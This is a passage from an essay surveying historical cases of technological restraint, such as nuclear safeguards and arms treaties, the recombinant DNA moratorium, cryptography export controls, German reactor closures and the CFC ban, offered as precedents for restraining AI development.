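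Knowledge of how to design a bomb is much less scarce than fissile material. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and within three years they had a credible design. The material is therefore the chokepoint, an input so hard to get that controlling it largely controls the technology. Some people hope that advanced chips could play the same role for AI.

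IAEA inspectors watch this material through what they call safeguards, which are essentially bookkeeping. A member without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and says where it is. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find. They weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. For each plant they calculate:

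missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, because no measurement is exact. The agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors of large plants therefore can't rely on the accounts alone.

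Accounting also fails if a government never declares a site. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol. Members that choose to accept it give inspectors more information and let them take samples at undeclared places.

Iran is a current example of inspectors losing access. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the UN nuclear agency's measure. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot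 proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They also do not know the exact location of one enrichment plant near Isfahan.

In November 2026 an influential body of Iranian clerics called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT (刁 and 沙达提, 2026, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*). SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that the bombing was counterproductive because it ended continuous monitoring. The attacks wrecked much of Iran's nuclear industry, but outsiders now know less about what is left.

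Export controls have also failed at times. India made its 1974 bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main suppliers responded by agreeing on common rules for what they would sell. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

According to SIPRI, the world has 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, of which only 10 tonnes are under safeguards or other monitoring. Nearly all the rest belongs to countries that already have nuclear weapons, so restricting access to fissile material mainly hinders countries that don't yet have them.

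### Why more countries did not build bombs

Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, so the gap between his figure and today's nine nuclear-armed countries does not measure what the NPT achieved. Many members never wanted a bomb and gave up little by joining. The countries that wanted one most could stay out, as Israel, India and Pakistan did. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for these differences in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to seek the bomb. No statistical method can fully separate the treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining, but their result suggests that the treaty had some effect.

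Alliances mattered as well. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American protection. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s and dropped it after Washington threatened to reconsider their alliance. Washington stopped Taiwan's programme twice, the second time in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States. Sweden, which had no such ally, gave up after a long public debate in which a major concern was that a bomb would take resources from its conventional forces.

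NPT membership did not stop Taiwan from trying to develop nuclear weapons. The treaty probably did more by making other kinds of pressure easier to apply. It gave the United States a rule to cite and inspectors whose findings it could use, but the pressure still depended on Taiwan having an ally in a position to threaten it. Military force has a poorer record. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq's weapons effort became larger and more secret.

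South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It had six by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them. By then the weapons had lost most of their value to his government, because Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some critics suspected that he also did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. He told the public about them in 1993, and inspectors compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the remaining uranium and found no sign of a hidden bomb.

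North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992, when their samples suggested that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but the two governments made a deal in 1994. North Korea shut down its plutonium production under inspection in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The shutdown lasted eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to the bomb. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

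Specialists use the term "breakout" for when a party leaves or cheats on an agreement and gains the banned capability before others can respond. North Korea now has about 60 warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Other governments have noticed what happened to countries that disarmed. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1996 in return for Russian, American and British assurances about its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

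### Limits on the largest arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their arsenals in 1972, in the SALT I agreement. They froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Engineers were already fitting several warheads to each missile, so both arsenals kept growing. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors watch. The 1991 START treaty cut long-range weapons. The world's total fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed as much as the treaties did.

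This system has since broken down. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and in 2019 it left the 1987 agreement after accusing Russia of breaking it. The remaining treaty, New START, was signed in 2010 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles, submarines and aircraft. Russia halted inspections in 2023, as Kiprinform's *Trump rejects Putin offer to extend New START limits after treaty expires* notes.

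New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Washington had not replied by then, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump rejected the offer that day and called for a better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told delegates in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported.

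He had in mind China, which has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three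 countries have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026. SIPRI expects Russia and the United States to deploy more in the years ahead, and France has ordered an increase. This growth weakens the NPT's bargain, because countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for a promise of disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running, this time mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

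### How long it took

No agreement stopped any of the first five nuclear powers. Later builders met more obstacles. South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya all started programmes but never finished a bomb, and since 1970 only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built one. But the agreements were slow to arrive. Eighteen years passed between the first bomb and the first treaty limiting tests, nearly twenty-five before the NPT took effect, and forty-two before Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles.

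The world came close to nuclear war in the meantime. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of firing it. Within ten months, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals and to sign the first test ban treaty.

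## Research and civil technologies held back

Restraint should be easier in civil science and industry than in weapons, because dropping an experiment or shutting a reactor is less risky than giving up a weapon. Sometimes it has been easier, but several of the best-known cases were brief, covered very little or were due in large part to high costs.

| Technology | What stopped | Where | For how long | Outcome |
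|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Everywhere, as far as anyone knows | Seven months from July 1974 | Ended by design |
| Heritable genome editing | Births of edited children | Everywhere except one Chinese project | Since 2015 | Broke in 2018, has held since |
| Mirror life | Plans to build a mirror cell | Among scientists who had considered it | Since 2024 | Holding, but untested |
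| Cryptography research | Very little | United States | About a decade of voluntary review | Broke |
| Strong encryption | Most exports | United States and some allies | About fifty years, to 2000 | Broke |
| Nuclear power | New reactors | United States | Late 1970s to 2013 | Ended when utilities started building again |
| Nuclear power | All reactors | Germany | Since April 2023 | Holding |
| Supersonic airliners | Flights over land | United States and many other countries | Since 1973 | Washington moved to lift its ban in 2025 |
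| CFCs | Nearly all production | Everywhere | Since 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | Held, with one large breach |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, and to have bacteria copy it. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in human intestines. In 1971 another biologist warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to insert foreign genes, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

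In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but there is no record of anyone defying it.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs, would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, turned these ideas into guidelines. It relaxed them over the next few years as the work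 proved safer than feared.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research easily passes the counterfactual test. Berg had already designed one of the experiments, and researchers began this kind of work as soon as the rules allowed it. By 1978 they had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. But the moratorium lasted only seven months, and its organisers intended from the start for the research to continue. They also left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. The Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat at about that time, partly to use genetic engineering for weapons, and no outsider could have checked what its scientists were doing.

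### Heritable genome editing

Since 2012 biologists have had a cheap tool, CRISPR, for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A child born from an embryo edited with CRISPR can pass the change on to their own children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create children this way until it was safe and had broad public support.

He Jiankui went ahead less than three years later. He tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although clinics already had a reliable way to stop an infected father passing on the virus. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, in addition to his prison sentence, and punished two colleagues. By then a third edited child had been born. The case closely fits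 the unilateralist's curse, because one small team could act even though nearly everyone in the field opposed it.

Nobody has confirmed another birth since. In 2019, eighteen scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium of about five years. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for ten years. These appeals are not legally binding, but more than seventy countries prohibit the practice. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since late 2015 from considering an application to try it, so nobody can legally start a trial there.

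But private investors are now funding work on embryo editing. In 2025 a start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, and another, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar aims. Both said they would not start pregnancies until their research had shown that editing was safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries with looser laws, such as the United Arab Emirates.

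It is hard to say how much the moratorium has prevented. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one, so few of them need editing. Many more parents might pay for a taller or cleverer child, but hundreds or thousands of genes affect such traits, and nobody can safely edit that many. If that becomes possible, the moratorium will be harder to maintain.

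### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use the same form of each, so their proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and their DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that chemists became interested because mirror molecules could lead to better medicines and perhaps to a deeper understanding of life.

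In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it properly either. If it found enough food that has no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group asked funders not to pay for such work unless compelling new evidence showed it was safe.

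At a meeting in Paris in June 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should create mirror life. Later that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists found it much harder to agree on which earlier steps to forbid. Chemists already make mirror proteins one at a time, and some want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly. But a mirror ribosome would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror enzymes, has argued that a complete cell is far off and that restrictions should not hold back useful research on the molecules.

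Agreement was not much closer by the following summer. In June, Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists who expect mirror life to become possible were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Ireland wrote in July that preventing it was proving harder than one might think. In November, Glickstein (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years, and described the policy discussion as still emerging.

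Mirror life is weak evidence of restraint for now. Nobody could build it today, and chemists can get most of the medical benefit without a living mirror cell. AI Impacts' standard would probably exclude it too, because a mirror plague would also endanger whoever released it. But scientists objected unusually early, when the technology was still at least a decade away and few careers and almost no profits depended on it. Bostrom's warning about narrow bans also applies, since work on ordinary artificial cells will continue and will teach people much of what they would need to build a mirror one.

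### Secret codes and public research

Cryptography, the science of codes, is the closest precedent in software. An encryption method is information, so it is very easy to copy. Until the 1970s, cryptography was almost entirely a government technology. In the United States it belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

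In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send each other. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) found in an internal NSA history that the agency considered the technique classified, although it accepted that the two men had not used secret material.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's work, warning that its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers that October so that the students would not have to take the risk, and the government did nothing. *Voluntary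 Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

The government's other attempts to control cryptography research also failed. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, not to disclose his own invention and threatened him with two years in prison, but it withdrew the order after protests. Inman wanted a law that would restrict cryptography research, but it was "dead on arrival" in Congress, in the words of the NSA's own history. The NSA also reviewed applications for research grants. It approved one from Ron Rivest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because the wording was too general to reveal the threat, and he used the money to help invent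 RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods.

Left with only persuasion, the NSA began in the early 1980s to invite researchers to send it their papers before publication, though they were free to ignore its advice. Wallerstein counted about 46 submissions by 1982. The agency objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. Its officials worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The system lasted about a decade and then, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs, "fell apart" as people found more uses for cryptography. By then it had stopped very little research.

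The NSA had more success where researchers and companies needed something from the government. In the 1970s IBM designed an encryption method that became the national standard. The agency wanted IBM to cut the length of its keys from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise made the code 256 times easier to break by trying every key. Banks and other companies used the weakened standard for more than twenty years.

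Secrecy had worked better in Britain. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency, devised essentially the same method as RSA. The agency kept it secret for 24 years, until 1997. But Rivest and two colleagues found it independently in 1977, so the rest of the world went without it for only about four years.

### Encryption exports

After failing to control research, the American government tried to control sales. It treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence for each export. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* why this also weakened encryption at home. Most computer companies made over half their sales abroad. Selling two versions was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse one, so many companies sold the weak version to everybody. Under a 1992 deal, the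 government made it easier to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which an ordinary computer of the time could break in about a month.

Diffie and Landau count fifty years of export controls on encryption and say that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years". That is impressive for a restriction on something so easy to copy, and people who cite encryption as proof that nobody can contain software usually leave it out. But much of the success came from lack of interest, because few people wanted encryption for most of those forty years. Inman said that in the 1970s hardly anyone except governments and drug dealers bought it. Even after strong products became available, he recalled, "there was no demand".

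The Internet changed this quickly, because shops and banks needed encryption to do business online and anyone could send a program abroad in seconds. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread to other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The government never claimed the power to stop printed code, so his supporters published PGP as a book and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. Volunteers around the world were also writing software, which left officials with no single company to regulate.

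The Clinton administration tried a compromise called Clipper, a chip that encrypted telephone calls with keys the government would hold. Industry and civil liberties groups opposed it, and few people bought it. By 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, five House committees had marked up a bill to loosen the export controls. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. The administration gave in that September. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) then let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and embargoes remained on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

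The restraint failed, as the determinist argument predicts, because the benefit became large and almost anyone could supply the product. Determinists cannot explain the delay as easily. According to Diffie and Landau, the controls reduced the use of strong encryption inside the United States as well as abroad, even though no law banned it.

### The request of 2026

In late 2026 the NSA's interest in private research became news again, this time because of AI. On 2 December it urged organisations responsible for national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography. These methods use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The next day *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and wanted any further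 work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Anthropic (2026) responded on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The two companies saw no immediate threat from these flaws, which they said did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They said they would not publish their methods, but did not announce a pause. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate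 threat’*, read the statement as an argument against restricting such research.

Accounts of what happened in private differ. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration did ask for a pause, that Google had also made progress, and that it was unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI. OpenAI may have imposed its own limit before any of this became public. Faisal cites a report that in mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

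The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected the day after the *Times* report. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this commercial interest does not weaken her argument.

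Good evidence supports her second point. Two companies independently found weaknesses at about the same time, just as Cocks and the MIT group had each invented the same method. But those companies have similar models and enormous computing power, which most others lack. VandeHei reports that they have not broken widely used encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

A pause would also not need to be permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. A pause would serve its purpose if it delayed attackers until most other organisations had done the same, even if somebody made the discovery the next day. But many organisations will take years, and spies can store messages now and decrypt them later. A pause could also leave defenders unaware of flaws that an enemy had already found. It is too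 early to say whether the companies held back at all, but they clearly could have continued.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In the early 1970s American officials expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000. The number peaked at 112 in 1990. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and nobody began building a new one between the late 1970s and 2013.

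The If Anyone Builds It website says that the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry by way of onerous regulations", and its authors regret this. Regulation did play a part. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators demanded expensive changes to plants that were already half built, and the delays added years of interest payments. But utilities had almost stopped ordering new plants before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and coal was cheap. Later studies also found that builders had become less productive and that poor project management had raised costs.

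France licensed an American reactor design, built more than fifty reactors in about two decades, and got roughly 70 per cent of its electricity from them. American utilities could have had far more nuclear power if their government had wanted it as much as France's did. The state-owned French utility could borrow cheaply and repeat the same design, while dozens of American companies each had to persuade investors that a reactor would pay. American utilities therefore stopped building reactors mostly because reactors were a bad investment rather than out of restraint, though public opposition and regulation helped make them one.

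The halt was also only partial. Existing reactors kept running, and yearly nuclear output more than tripled between 1980 and 2019 as the last plants opened and operators reduced the time reactors stood idle. Two new reactors in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. They were so late partly because the industry had lost much of its building skill when construction stopped for 35 years. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050, and technology companies have been signing contracts for nuclear electricity to run their data centres.

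### Germany's reactors

Germany gave up working nuclear reactors. In 2010 it had 17, which produced about 22 per cent of its electricity, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had just extended their working lives. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel's government shut eight German reactors within days and soon set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, because the government had briefly extended the deadline after Russia cut off most gas supplies to Germany.

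Few cases pass the counterfactual test so clearly, because the reactors would have kept making money for years. The state later agreed to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity in the first years, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Many people think the decision was a serious mistake. Even if it was, a rich democracy gave up a valuable technology because its voters feared it.

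Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power followed a large anti-nuclear movement that had existed since the 1970s and a phase-out law that an earlier government passed in 2002. The decision has held so far, and the owners are dismantling the plants, so reversing it would mean building new ones. But it applies only to Germany, which buys electricity from neighboring France, where the reactors were kept.

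### Supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud double bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the American government tested how many booms the public would accept by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, making 1,253 booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land, and many other countries made similar rules.

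The ban did not stop anyone from building such aircraft. Concorde, a British and French airliner, carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, and military jets kept flying at supersonic speeds. But only 14 Concordes entered commercial service. They burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, so they struggled to make money even over the ocean, where they could legally fly at full speed. The ban ruled out what might have been the best routes, such as New York to Los Angeles, but high costs might well have kept supersonic travel rare even without the ban.

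The rule also limited speed rather than noise, so even a quiet supersonic aircraft would have had to fly slower than sound over land. This probably discouraged companies from reducing the noise that had led to the ban. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. If an aircraft flies high enough and not much faster than sound, warmer air below bends the shock wave back upwards before it reaches the ground. In June 2025 Trump ordered the aviation agency to replace the ban with a noise standard. The ban had lasted 52 years, and the government chose to end it after new technology had weakened the reason for it.

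### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and for cleaning electronics. By the 1980s industry was making about a million tonnes a year. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that the gases would drift up and destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring.

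The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, originally required rich countries to halve their production of CFCs by 1999, but later amendments tightened this to a ban from 1996, with a few exceptions. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for much of their switch to substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining soon became the easier choice. Every country is now a member, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

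Without the treaty, companies would almost certainly have kept making CFCs in large amounts, so the case passes the counterfactual test for the chemicals themselves. But people did not have to give up the benefits of CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it said it could produce substitutes within about five years if rules created a market for them. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with little more than water. Many of the first substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

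The ban was so cheap relative to its expected benefits that there was little reason to fear stopping alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, it expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion. Forecasts over such a long period are rough, but even if the agency had overestimated the benefits of acting alone fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained. Stopping was therefore the better choice whatever other countries did, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt used earlier to describe AI races.

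Some manufacturers broke the ban on CFC-11, a chemical once common in foam. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper. After the Chinese government cracked down, emissions fell again by 2019. The violation lasted for years but delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Scientists could detect it from another country because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

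## The conditions under which restraint has held

Rich countries gave up CFCs within a decade of agreeing to cut them, while the ban on gas shells collapsed in the first big war that tested it. Several researchers have tried to explain such differences, some by collecting examples of restraint and others by developing theories of when arms control succeeds.

### Collections of cases

Matthijs Maas has the longest list of candidate cases of restraint. In an online comment, he put the number at about 160 and said that many needed much more analysis. He also rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how far it applies to human-level AI, and calls these ratings subjective. He includes delays that nobody decided on. In Verfassungsblog, for example, he lists the flying shuttle, which reached weavers in 1733 after five thousand years in which apparently nobody thought of it, as well as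 Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, which was never built. Maas thinks that people have held back unilaterally more readily when a project would take years to pay off and earn nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

AI Impacts has the strictest standard, since it requires someone to give up substantial value because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that its researchers had investigated by late 2023:

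| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the Earth artificially) | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
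| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose) | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards answer for harm in a trial but not for harm from delay |

The geoengineering figure is uncertain because nobody has tried it on a large scale, and the side effects could be serious. Challenge trials never stopped altogether. Researchers have long used them for treatable diseases such as malaria, and in 2021 a British team deliberately exposed 36 volunteers to the virus that causes COVID-19, though not to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says the project also covers people who merely "showed hesitation or caution", which is much less than giving something up.

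A third collection looks for cases that resemble AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity nearly always spread. In *Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?*, Harrison (2023) replies that electricity is a poor comparison because individual tinkerers developed it, while a few huge companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between states. Harrison therefore chose cases by who was developing the technology, what they hoped to gain and why others objected, and included only those with a protest movement.

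Harrison then guessed how many percentage points the protests added to the chance of each outcome. His estimates run from 1–10 points for stricter international rules on CFCs to 40–70 for some British climate policies. He gives 30–50 for Europe's unofficial moratorium on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. These figures deserve little weight, since he spent only a few hours on each case and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

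In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a geoengineering balloon over northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison thinks universities give way to such pressure more easily than companies with large investments. Companies selling genetically modified crops did lose in Europe despite heavy lobbying, but farmers elsewhere kept planting their seeds, and European farmers still feed imported modified soya to their animals.

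### Why the lists give no success rate

The success rate of restraint is unknown because nobody knows, even roughly, how many technologies people have seriously considered holding back. If the total is 200, Maas's 160 cases give a rate of 80 per cent and restraint looks normal, but if it is 16,000, the rate is 1 per cent.

The errors run in both directions. A weapon that never got past the design stage may have left no public record, and even well-documented failures get little attention. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies, uses the term "innovation bias" for scholars' habit of studying how technologies rise and neglecting how they fall, which it is meant to correct. But compilers also find what they look for. AI Impacts began by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing for possible cases of restraint, a method that will mostly turn up cases somebody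 already thinks of as restraint.

Some of the technologies Maas lists worked badly or became unnecessary. He attributes the end of Excalibur, an American plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, to treaties and concerns about risk, but its designers never got it to work as a weapon. He also lists Project West Ford, which put half a billion copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. The United States then dropped the idea largely because communications satellites did the job better.

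Many other entries concern one or two countries, so they show that a government can stop its own work but not that the world would go without the technology. A list of successes also cannot show which conditions produced them, because the failures may have happened under the same conditions.

### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare successful and failed attempts at arms control, from ancient rules against poison to modern treaties. They conclude that an agreement has to be both desirable and feasible to succeed.

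Whether governments want to limit a weapon depends on how useful it is and how horrible they think it is. A weapon can be horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately or threatens to upset the political order. Usefulness matters more. Most governments have given up gas, but those that have nuclear weapons consider them indispensable, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

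Feasibility depends on four things:

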